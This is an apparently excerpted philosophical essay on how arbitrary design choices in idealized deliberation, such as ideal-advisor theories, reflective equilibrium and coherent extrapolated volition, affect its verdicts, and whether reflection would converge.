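# How arbitrary design choices change the verdicts of idealized deliberation

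## What idealized deliberation is and what has to be decided before it can run

Idealized deliberation is a hypothetical process in which one or more people reflect under better conditions than real life allows. Its conclusion, or verdict, serves as a standard of value. Moral philosophers use it to say what is good for someone, or which principles a person has reason to accept. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to specify what a very capable machine should aim at, because they think programmers cannot write down everything people care about but might be able to describe a process that would work it out. In both uses, the verdict takes precedence over people's present opinions. But someone has to set up the process, and a different set-up that looks no worse might lead to a different verdict.

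*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) describes someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing that it holds water. In an obvious sense, this person does not want to drink from the glass. We can tell by asking what they would want if they knew what was in it, and that one fact settles the question. The same person might also wonder whether to give up a well-paid job and look after an ageing parent. They would have to learn a good deal, imagine both lives, listen to people who disagree, and perhaps change their mind about what matters to them. It is much less clear that every way of thinking this through would lead to the same answer.

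### Forms of idealized deliberation

The simplest theory in this family holds that something is good for a person if she would desire it when fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the standard counterexample. A woman wants to go to the cinema, so it is good for her to look up the showing times. Her fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, in which supplying the imagined condition changes the thing the theorist wanted to define. Peter Railton proposed a repair in 1986, which the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. An actual person, A, becomes A+ when he is given complete knowledge of himself and his world, and flawless skill at choosing means to his ends. A+ is then asked what he would want the ordinary A to want in A's actual circumstances.

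Theories of this kind are called ideal-advisor theories, a name that comes from the philosopher Connie Rosati. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's work, notes that the advisor must comprehend the possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. In other versions, John Harsanyi wanted the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice, and John Rawls wanted careful reflection on what it would be like to carry out each plan. Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish two ways of arriving at an advisor. A theorist can stipulate a version of the person with certain traits, such as infinite speed of thought, or can extrapolate by starting from the actual person and following the changes that certain experiences would bring about.

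Reflective equilibrium is Rawls's method for moral and political philosophy. The deliberator begins with her considered judgments, meaning those she makes when reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she is in equilibrium once they agree. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, but is drawn to the principle of minimising deaths, must revise the judgment or the principle. In the "wide" version that most defenders favour, she must consider every principle she might plausibly adopt and all the relevant arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the pure form of this version as impossibly demanding. Rawls granted that even one person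 may have no unique equilibrium, and that both the starting judgments and the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles she settles on.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea to all of humanity. He begins with a case much like the glass of bleach. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. In a harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code his volition would favor for a benevolent superintelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky accepts that versions of Fred living through different possible histories would probably write different AIs. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people had more knowledge and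 quicker minds, came closer to their own ideals of themselves, and had developed further together, with weight given to wishes that agree. Yudkowsky means it as a starting point. The AI would first use the extrapolated wishes to check whether people want this kind of process or a different one.

A fourth group of proposals gives an AI the output of simulated human deliberation as its goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good I would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal precise. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding the right values instead of a list of them.) Christiano did not think the result was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but thought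 it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's approach leaves the hard work to a group of uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains. It favors using neuroscience to extract the human decision procedure, then idealizing it by that procedure's own criteria. The objection seems to describe Christiano's approach correctly, though leaving the work to uploads may be sensible anyway. Somebody must still choose whom to emulate, what the emulations are given to read and how they signal that they have finished.

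### What someone has to fix in advance

A design parameter is any feature of the process that someone must set before it can run. A specification gives a setting for every parameter, and a run is one execution of a specification from start to verdict. The parameters fall into four groups: starting conditions, the order of information and arguments, participants, and procedural rules.

Starting conditions include whose views go in, from what point in that person's life, and after what filtering. Rawls, for example, allowed deliberators to discard judgments in which they have little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on reflective equilibrium describes a hypothetical person with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty, but hesitantly and without a clear idea of what they involve. The filter removes these hesitant judgments before reflection starts,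 although reflection might have turned up principles to support them. This person may well end up a consistent extremist with the filter, but perhaps not without it.

No deliberator can take in all the arguments at once, so the arguments have to come in some order. Some advocates of reflective equilibrium even propose a deliberate sequence for the thought experiments. The philosopher David Sobel gives a reason to expect order to matter for ideal advisors in particular. Sobel argues that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An advisor who spends forty years in a monastery and then forty as a trader experiences trading differently from one who trades first. Sobel considers a remedy in which the advisor forgets each life before beginning the next and recovers all the memories at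 the end, but doubts that it works, because suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it and the process might drive the advisor mad.

Yudkowsky would start with the people now alive as participants and include chimpanzees later only if those people's extrapolated wishes favored it. Infants are a harder case because an infant's wishes, extrapolated on their own, may never lead to anything like an adult human mind. The expectation that babies will grow into people lies with the parents and the genes, not in a six-month-old's psychology. Yudkowsky leaves the matter to the extrapolated majority, but concedes that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

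Procedural rules cover how long the process lasts, what counts as finishing and what happens when participants disagree. For example, if 60 percent of humanity has a weak and confused preference and 10 percent has a strong and clear one that conflicts with it, a simple majority vote favours the 60 percent. Yudkowsky's original rule could favour the 10 percent because it also counts strength and clarity.

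If each of the four kinds of choice had only five defensible options, there would be 5⁴ = 625 specifications, and a realistic count is surely far higher. Many of them may well give the same verdict, but nobody can tell which ones from the list of options alone.

### Four kinds of variation

Yudkowsky was relaxed about much of this. In one passage of his 2004 essay, he mentions the AI program's random seeds, a bird chirping at the programmers' window, and initial definitions of volition that might settle into different self-consistent end points. Each could change humanity's future in a quite different way.

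A procedure may include steps that depend on chance, such as drawing lots for who speaks first or sampling a simulated person's next sentence from several likely ones. Two runs with the same specification and inputs but different random seeds can then end differently. These differences are called run-to-run variance.

The bird is a matter of sensitive dependence, in which a very small initial difference grows into a large later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives a weak and a strong definition. In the weak sense, there is some fixed distance such that, however close together two starting points have to be, one can find a pair that eventually ends up further apart than that. The strong sense adds a rate. For almost all neighbouring starting points the gap grows roughly as

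d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt), with λ > 0,

where d(0) is the initial gap and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of divergence. (In a bounded system the growth has to stop somewhere.) Suppose λ is 1 per day. A gap of one millionth then reaches a size of 1 in about fourteen days, and making the initial gap a thousand times smaller delays this by only a week. So better measurement of a deliberator's starting state helps much less than one might hope.

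Rawls had path dependence in mind when he referred to the course of reflection. Path dependence means that the end point depends on the order of the steps, even when every run takes the same steps. Suppose a deliberator accepts any persuasive principle that does not conflict with one she has already accepted. If she reads two persuasive essays whose principles contradict each other, she will accept only the principle from the essay she reads first. The process is not random, and the difference between the two runs is not small.

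Finally, two specifications can differ in their participants or their rules, as with the majority vote and Yudkowsky's weighing of strength and clarity. Another example is Yudkowsky's case of different initial definitions leading to different end points. In practice, these kinds of difference mix. If the specification orders arguments at random, path dependence will show up as run-to-run variance, and sensitive dependence can let a trivial random event change the verdict.

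Fixing the random seed removes noise between runs, but it doesn't remove sensitivity to small changes in the input or the need for arbitrary design choices. A computer ordinarily produces "random" numbers by applying a deterministic rule to a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the hardware and software also repeat exactly, a rerun with the same seed reproduces the earlier run step by step. Sensitive dependence doesn't require randomness, however. The systems in which mathematicians study chaos are deterministic, meaning that a given state always leads to the same later history. If one comma in one argument changes, the program starts from a slightly different state and may follow a completely different course, even with the same seed. Fixing the seed also doesn't settle which essay should come first or whether infants count. The seed is itself another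 design parameter, and nobody could give a reason for choosing one value over another.

Whether people who deliberate are sensitive in the strict sense is an open empirical question. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of evidence on scales from molecules to societies, found that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale. The retina, for example, responds in a regular pattern to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second, and chaotically above fifteen. Recordings of the whole brain during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Chaos in the brain's electrical activity need not carry over to considered judgments, because a person's neurons could fire differently on every occasion while the person reaches the same conclusion each time. The review also notes that some human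 behaviour is predictable long in advance. This evidence shows only that sensitive dependence in deliberation is a real possibility.

### How often two runs agree

A simple number helps to describe run-to-run variance. Suppose a procedure returns verdict A with probability p and verdict B otherwise. Two independent runs both return A with probability p², and both return B with probability (1−p)². The probability that they agree is therefore

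p² + (1−p)².

| Probability of A on one run | Probability that two runs agree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 |

Even if a procedure with two possible verdicts favours A seven times in ten, two runs of it agree only 58 percent of the time, slightly more often than two coin tosses. The agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities of the verdicts, so with five equally likely verdicts it falls to 20 percent.

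The agreement rate covers one specification at a time. Suppose one specification returns A with probability 0.95 and a rival returns A with probability 0.05. Two runs of the same specification agree with probability 0.905, so anyone who tested only one of them would call it reliable. But a run of the first agrees with a run of the second with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing the seed can also mislead, because it raises the agreement rate of the procedure that returns A with probability 0.7 from 0.58 to 1, although three seeds in ten would still have given B.

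### Verdicts that make things valuable and verdicts that indicate value

How much these choices matter depends on whether the verdict makes something valuable or only indicates that it is. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises the same question about idealized selves. Is something in my interest because my ideal self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest? The verdict is called constitutive on the first answer and evidential on the second.

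Muehlhauser and Williamson use this distinction to separate ideal-advisor theories from coherent extrapolated volition. Ideal-advisor theorists typically try to define what it is for something to be valuable to a person. Muehlhauser and Williamson understand extrapolating a person's volition as a technique an AI could use to learn what that person values, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. The two approaches are not always separated this way. *Normative extrapolated volition* makes the constitutive claim that extrapolation is an account of what "right" means, and distinguishes this from the proposal about what to build. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reads Railton as holding that natural facts, independent of anyone's opinions, constitute what is good for a person, which seems to leave some room for treating the advisor's wish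 as a sign of those facts. Reflective equilibrium can also be understood in either way. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents it as an account of justification rather than truth, and some moral realists take its results as evidence of moral facts that hold independently of it.

Suppose one run returns A, another returns B, and the two exclude each other. If the verdict is evidential, there is a fact about which is better, so at least one run is wrong, and the variation between runs sets a minimum error rate. In the 0.7 procedure, at least 30 percent of runs must be wrong, and 70 percent are if B is the better option. Agreement between runs doesn't set a maximum error rate, because a procedure that returns A 99 times in 100 may be wrong 99 times in 100.

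If the verdict is constitutive, neither run can be mistaken in this way, because there is no further fact to be wrong about. The variation is then indeterminacy, meaning that the theory has not settled whether A or B is good. Muehlhauser and Williamson hold that a definition of value must give an unambiguous answer in every case, and by that standard any such variation is a defect. The standard may be too strict. A definition of "heap" that gave a sharp answer for every number of grains would be suspect, because "heap" is vague, and perhaps "good for her" is vague too. But vagueness explains variation in close calls better than it explains a case where one order of reading makes a life of solitude best and another makes it worst.

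In proposals like Christiano's, the simulated verdict plays both roles. The designer may regard it as evidence of what people really value, but the AI's goal is whatever the verdict turns out to be. If the definition doesn't specify which run counts, the goal is undetermined.

A designer who treats verdicts as evidence can try to find out which of the competing specifications is more accurate by testing each on questions with known answers. A constitutive theorist has no independent answer to test against, and critics argue that this makes the choice of specification arbitrary and robs the verdict of its authority.

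## The view that sensitivity removes the verdict's authority

A verdict has authority over someone if she has reason to give up her present opinion when the two conflict. Some philosophers argue that the verdict of an idealized deliberation cannot have this authority if an equally good specification of the deliberation would have produced a different verdict. Suppose Susan wants to stay in medicine and a fully informed version of her advises her to leave. On this view, that advice gives her no reason to leave if another version, just as well informed, would have advised her to stay.

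The argument developed in a debate about full-information accounts of well-being. These accounts require an advisor who knows what it would be like to live each of a person's possible lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. Most of his reasons concern the advisor and how she acquires this knowledge.

### Sobel's objections and the amnesia model

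Susan's outlook changes as she ages, so there are many fully informed Susans. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, asks whether a theorist should idealize her at 5, at 20 or at her present age of 50. Choosing the end of her life, when she has the most experience, makes the problem worse, because she has many possible futures and would be a different old woman in each. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Muehlhauser and Williamson think it is just as serious for an AI that extrapolates a person's volition, and they consider the obvious solutions. Picking one moment seems arbitrary. Combining the voices requires a way to weigh what Susan wants at 20 against what she wants at 50. Anyone who assumes that the voices agree is making a substantive claim and has to defend it.

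The philosopher J. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that a person may have several possible advisors even at a single moment. No human being can know everything, so a fully informed Susan must have a different mind from the actual Susan. Her mind could be changed in many ways to hold all the facts, and one change might make her patient and detached while another made her restless. There may then be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

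Sobel uses a first kiss to show how one experience can spoil the next. An advisor has to know what each of Susan's possible first kisses would be like, but after several, the advisor can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Campbell makes a similar point about an advisor who lives the possible lives one after another with her memory intact. If President Kennedy's assassination occurs in many of them, the news will shock her properly only the first time. Which lives she misjudges therefore depends on the order in which she lives them.

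Sobel thinks the most plausible repair is the amnesia model, in which the advisor forgets each life before living the next and regains all her memories at the end. Since she lives each life as if it were the only one, their order doesn't affect how each one feels to her.

Sobel thinks the trouble reappears when the memories return. The advisor then has an outlook formed by all the lives together, which may be very different from the outlook she had while living any one of them. Suppose one of the lives was quiet and contented, spent in a village where she had never heard of most of the alternatives. When she later remembers it alongside lives of fame, scholarship and travel, village life may seem limited. She might now be seeing it more accurately, or she might have lost the ability to appreciate it, and the amnesia model gives no way to tell which. Someone must also specify how the memories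 return, including their order if they come back one at a time.

A theorist can respond to the worry that the process might drive the advisor mad by requiring her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Susan to speak for her would stay sane. Sobel also worries that the advisor might grow so used to near-perfection that she judges Susan better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern's analysis of Sobel's paper, dismisses both worries as anthropomorphism. They do seem weaker than the other objections, because they depend on guesses about how a very strange being would react. The difficulty about the returning memories doesn't depend on such a guess, since any advisor has to judge from some outlook.

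Gwern also replies, more generally, that Sobel assumes the advisor must never make a mistake. If she may sometimes misjudge a life, she can live the lives in any order, with or without amnesia, and still give useful advice. This reply helps people who treat the verdict as evidence, but not constitutive theorists, because on their view there is nothing the advisor could be mistaken about.

Campbell avoids the problem by asking his advisor which of two lives was more satisfying from the inside, rather than what she wants for Susan. She relives the lives as often as she needs to, and gives a life two points for each comparison it wins and one for a tie. Campbell expects all competent advisors to produce the same ranking, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. But that fact holds before any advisor reports it, and Campbell accepts that the ranking does not depend on her.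 The ranking also does not settle what is good for Susan overall. Campbell allows that someone's most satisfying possible life might be a serial killer's, which most people, even when idealized, would hopefully not want for themselves.

### Rosati on the missing vantage point

Connie Rosati's 1995 critique challenges the idea that one person could take in all these lives from a single vantage point. On her view, to be a person is to occupy a particular perspective, and a person's traits affect what she remembers and appreciates. Campbell illustrates the worry with an obtuse advisor who can live a sensitive person's life from the inside but becomes obtuse again on waking and has to judge the life in that condition. Different traits would only give him different blind spots. Some lives also require incompatible traits. Nobody can, for example, delight in relieving suffering and in causing it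 at the same moment. An advisor with no particular traits or attachments may have no basis for choosing.

Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate two such lives at once, but replies that people compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream without tasting both together. He is right that comparison doesn't require simultaneous appreciation. But people judge both flavors by the same standard, whereas in Rosati's cases the person's standard of comparison may change from one life to the next.

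Rosati also doubts that the fully informed self would have any authority for the actual person. Norlin reports that her argument starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu describes one of Rosati's complaints as being that a full-information account identifies Susan with her current motives, although she may have an ideal of the person she wants to become that conflicts with them. Beaulieu answers that such ideals are among her motives. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the ideal should have against the motives it conflicts with, and two informed Susans could weigh them differently.

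### Enoch's question

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks what reason a subjectivist has to idealize anyone. A subjectivist holds that things are good for a person because she wants them. Enoch compares idealization to looking after a watch. We charge the battery and clean the mechanism so that the watch will show the right time, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Enoch writes, in a passage quoted in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), that "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Someone who believes in independent facts about value can explain in the same way why reflection needs good conditions, but a subjectivist denies that there are any such facts.

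Enoch grants that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but thinks this is not enough, since a theorist could construct any number of theories to give whatever results he wanted. People do trust their desires more when they are well informed, but Enoch thinks this is because they take those desires as a guide to values that exist regardless. He allows an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel observes that this exception is large, because many prominent defenders of idealization present their accounts as revisions of this kind.

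By 2009 Sobel thought that informed-desire accounts, despite their problems, were still the most plausible ones available. He replies to Enoch that there is an independent fact to track, namely what each option would be like. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants a marriage she has falsely imagined. Better information corrects this without assuming anything about what is good for her. Similarly, a careful ice-cream taster cleanses her palate between flavours, and the testers vary the order, so that she finds out what each flavour is like. Nobody has to know her favourite in advance. Enoch was apparently not persuaded, since he titled his rejoinder *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

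Sobel's answer gives a good reason to prefer informed desires to uninformed ones, but it does not help us choose between two informed Susans who disagree. If both know exactly what a life in medicine is like and only one wants it, both are responding to medicine as it really is. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot supply an accurate picture of every option, and he argued in his 1994 paper that it is hard to see how any idealization could.

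### Carlsmith on choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks what could make one idealization procedure the right one. He discusses the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. He begins with a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its code. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the goal in the slot had stayed the same. Human beings have no such slot. On the view Carlsmith discusses, their values are whatever the procedure produces, so a theorist cannot require the procedure to leave those values unchanged. Yet some procedures are clearly unacceptable, because brainwashing or rewiring could make a person want to maximize suffering or eat bricks.

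It is harder to decide whether an altruist's idealized self should read a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose the altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She can see the book as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life, and she knows that she would take the second view after reading it.

Carlsmith objects that full information, which looks like a procedure anyone could recommend without consulting the person's own attitudes, leaves too much open. Two versions of someone who had read all the same books could still have very different values because of path dependence. Knowledge also doesn't resolve every conflict. Many subjectivists follow Hume in thinking that facts alone cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake. If so, someone who knows all the facts will still have to decide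 how much a simple principle should count against a stubborn intuition. Scientists have reason to value simplicity if the truth in their field is often simple, but a subjectivist who borrows their balance lacks that reason, because on her view there is no independent truth about value for simplicity to indicate.

Full information would also require an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons no human could understand. This being thinks creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien. Strangeness alone may not be a strong objection. Sobel remarks that a visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't feel threatened by the preferences she would form if she knew the town as well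 as they do. But the visitor can try the restaurant, while Carlsmith could not check the patterns of light without becoming the being whose judgment is in question.

The person might instead choose a procedure by her actual attitudes, but these may conflict too. She may be torn between a dispassionate way of reflecting and a more emotional one. Carlsmith compares her to a group that disagrees about voting procedures and is told to settle the matter by a vote, using the best procedure. Her choice may also depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast, in which case the choice of procedure is itself sensitive to arbitrary factors. And if her present attitudes to procedures are final, they cannot be mistaken, even if she wants to lock in her current beliefs before learning anything more.

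The reply that she wouldn't want this if she were better informed is circular, because it lets her idealized attitudes choose the procedure when some procedure must already have idealized them. A theorist can make this circle consistent by accepting any procedure whose product would endorse it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing, since it led her to pursue paperclips. The altruist may likewise be glad of her choice whether she reads the novel or leaves it unread.

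Carlsmith also considers adding supervisors. In one version, ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, taking no step that ten further copies would reject after a thousand years of thinking about it. A theorist could instead specify a hundred copies or a billion years, and whatever the choice, a more careful procedure might have caught a mistake. This regress seems less damaging than the circle, because it matters only if the extra checking would change the verdict. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has final authority, and that people must partly create their values by choosing.

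### Whether the indeterminacy is mere vagueness

A defender of idealization can reply that this sensitivity is only vagueness, like that of "heap", and often harmless. As Carlsmith says, there really are bald people, wherever the exact limit lies. A reader commenting on Gwern's analysis compares a day spent with a good book to a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Most people can rank those without settling every detail of the ideal advisor. Another reader suggests that if some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. On this view, there may be no wrong answer to whether Susan should stay in medicine or leave.

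This answers someone who objects to variation as such, so the objector must first show that the variation is large. Suppose reasonable definitions of baldness put the limit anywhere between 5,000 and 20,000 hairs. They classify a man with 10,000 hairs differently, but they all count a man with 50 as bald and a man with 100,000 as not bald. If the order of reading can turn the same person into either a committed altruist or a committed egoist, the variation extends beyond borderline cases, and both resulting selves may be free of doubt. But Carlsmith says only that such effects seem possible. How often careful reflection has them is an empirical question that arguments about the concept of an ideal advisor can't settle.

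The objector also has to show that there is no principled limit on which specifications count. Nobody proposes 200,000 hairs as the cutoff for baldness. But if nothing rules out brainwashing, then for almost any outcome, some procedure will favour it, and no clear cases will remain. Carlsmith's arguments about circularity and self-endorsement matter more here than the possibility that two careful readers disagree. He considers drawing the line by distrusting any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could convince people of anything. This test is imperfect, because people become attached to their home towns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and some manipulative messages may work only because of what they say. But a rough boundary can still exclude brainwashing, even if it leaves the novel in doubt.

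Sensitivity to design choices might remove the verdict's authority on only some questions. The idealized verdict was supposed to give Susan a reason to overrule her own opinion, whereas nobody has to give anything up because a man is borderline bald. If her informed selves disagree about whether she should leave medicine, they give her no such reason, and she can stay without ignoring better advice. But if they all tell her not to drink the bleach, their disagreement about medicine doesn't weaken that advice.

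## The view that thorough reflection would converge

The disagreement between Susan's informed selves would matter much less if it were temporary. Perhaps one of them has missed an argument, or hasn't noticed that two of her beliefs conflict, and with more time both would give the same advice. On this view, arbitrary details of a specification, such as the order of the essays or whose opinions the deliberators start from, would affect how they deliberate but not their final verdict, as long as they had enough time and information and could correct each other's mistakes.

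### Smith's claim and the comparison with science and mathematics

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a strong form of this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that something is desirable, in the sense that gives people reasons to act, only if everyone whose desires had survived all reasoned criticism would desire it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why he needed everyone to agree. A person's desires can be well informed, general and coherent and still be idiosyncratic, so without agreement the theory would make morality relative to the person. Agreement among actual people would not be enough, because even if they all happened to want only to maximize pleasure in the world, other possible people could want something else just as coherently. Smith therefore required every possible rational being to converge.

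Smith expected argument to produce this convergence. A coherent person who changes her mind about what is desirable also changes what she wants. People should lose confidence in unsupported claims as arguments improve and they become more sensitive to those arguments. Smith also cited history as evidence. The examples in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* include the decline of slavery, the growth of workers' and women's rights, and rising support for animal rights.

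In science, people who start with different opinions often come to agree as evidence accumulates. Suppose a coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four. One scientist is 99 percent sure that it favours heads, and another thinks this only 1 percent likely. Once they have seen ten more heads than tails, the doubter should, by Bayes's theorem, be 99.8 percent sure that it favours heads, whatever order the tosses came in. But they will agree only if the doubter gave that possibility some chance to begin with and both scientists agree about how strongly each toss counts. Two people reflecting on whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others may disagree about how strongly their reactions count as evidence. One treats her horror as evidence that pushing is wrong, while the other discounts his as a reflex. Thinking about more cases of the same kind could make each more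 confident in their own view.

Mathematicians agree widely without doing experiments, so mathematics may be a better comparison. The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) suggests that we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent desires as among fully coherent beliefs about what we can know without observation. The comparison has some force, because mathematicians can't prove their axioms and have to justify them in a way that resembles reflective equilibrium. For example, they need the axiom of Replacement to prove that certain very large infinite ordinals exist, which is hardly more self-evident than the claim that murder is bad. But mathematicians' agreement is most impressive on what follows from given axioms. When they disagree about an axiom, they can study systems with and without it, whereas Susan has to either stay in medicine or leave.

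### Why Smith gave up his argument

Smith now thinks that his 1994 argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each work towards reflective equilibrium. Each considers the other's premises and rejects them for reasons he finds satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. To decide which of them is an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises deserved to be trusted. He can't choose the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because on his theory that truth depends on where ideal reasoners converge. In 1994 he tried to exclude anyone guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he never showed how to define either without assuming the answer.

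Smith still believes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but he now derives them from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent reliably does what she has reason to do, and would still do it in somewhat different circumstances. Other people could stop her by interfering, and so could her earlier self, for example by destroying an ability she would need later. He concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities they need to satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone. If the argument works, it provides some common ground without anyone having to run a deliberation. But these two desires can conflict with each other and with the agent's other desires, and Smith requires only that they be "suitably strong". Two agents who met this requirement could apparently still weigh the desires differently and give Susan different advice.

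Some theorists don't need different people to converge. In a 1999 reply to Smith, Sobel describes a Humean view on which a person's properly formed desires give her reasons even if other people, deliberating just as well, would form different desires. Shinger and Shcanlon would then have different reasons. But this view still requires convergence between runs of the same person's deliberation. If Susan would become a Shinger after reading in one order and a Shcanlon after reading in another, the Humean has to say which desires count as hers.

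### What convergence requires mathematically

Suppose that a number represents each deliberator's position, and let f be one step of reflection, which turns a position x into f(x). Starting points wash out if there is some k below 1 such that, for every pair of positions x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k · |x − y|.

Mathematicians call such an f a contraction. If each step multiplies the difference between two deliberators by 0.8, about 1 percent of it remains after 20 steps (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). A contraction on the number line has exactly one resting point, and repeated steps approach it from any starting point.

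Two people could move closer together with every step of reflection and still stay far apart forever, if each step removes a much smaller share of their remaining difference than the last. For example, if the first step removes 10 percent of the remaining difference, the second 1 percent, the third 0.1 percent and so on, about 89 percent of the original difference is never removed.

A contraction limits the effect of small differences in procedure. Suppose that under each of two specifications, every step of reflection shrinks the distance between any two positions to at most 0.8 times what it was. If the two specifications never differ by more than 1 point in a single step from the same position, their end points can differ by at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 points, so a designer who relies on convergence has to know how strong it is.

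The order of arguments can still affect the verdict after the starting point no longer does. Suppose essay A moves any reader halfway towards 0 and essay B moves any reader halfway towards 100. Each essay halves the difference between two readers, so both are contractions. But someone who starts at 50 ends at 62.5 if she reads A and then B, and at 37.5 if she reads B and then A. If she keeps rereading them in turn, she will eventually alternate between about 33 and 67, and her verdict will depend on which essay she read last.

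When a process has two stable end points, starting points that are close together can lead to permanently different results. For example, if each member of a very large group asks three random people every day and adopts their majority opinion, an opinion held by a share x of the group today will be held by 3x² − 2x³ tomorrow. An opinion that starts at 51 percent reaches 99.9 percent after twelve days, but one that starts at 49 percent falls to 0.1 percent. More discussion won't bring the two groups together, because both have almost stopped changing. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, applies this to one person's moral views. It also mentions a worse case, in which she moves chaotically among several end points as she revisits old arguments, and never settles on a conclusion.

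### Agreement within a run

Both groups in the last example end in near-unanimity, but that doesn't show that discussion revealed the right answer, as an observer who saw only one group might conclude. A model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 shows why more exactly. In each round, every participant replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. Suppose A starts at 0 and B at 100. A gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and B's 0.1, while B gives A's opinion 0.3 and his own 0.7.

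| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 16 | 52 | 36 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 41.2 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 24.85 | 25.45 | 0.60 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.6 in every round, and the two end up agreeing at 25. B gives A's view three times as much weight as A gives B's, so A's starting view counts for three quarters of the result and B's for one quarter (0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25). If A starts at 100 and B at 0, they agree just as quickly, but at 75, which is 50 points higher.

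Unanimity at the end of a discussion, whether among people or language models, is therefore weak evidence that the starting views didn't matter. Only something outside the discussion could remove their influence. If A and B also moved a tenth of the way towards the same experimental result after each round, every discussion would end at that result, wherever each of them started. The comparison with science assumes that moral reflection has an equivalent of the experimental result.

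### Forethought's doubts

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on what people would do with the long-term future, argues against expecting convergence. It concludes that, even in reasonably good conditions and with superintelligent advisers for everyone, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about.

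Forethought argues that present agreement is poor evidence that reflection would converge, partly because people with different ultimate aims want many of the same things as means to those aims. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that satisfied preferences matter will both want good health. But if they could reshape lives completely, the first might aim for an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might find worthless. People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of.

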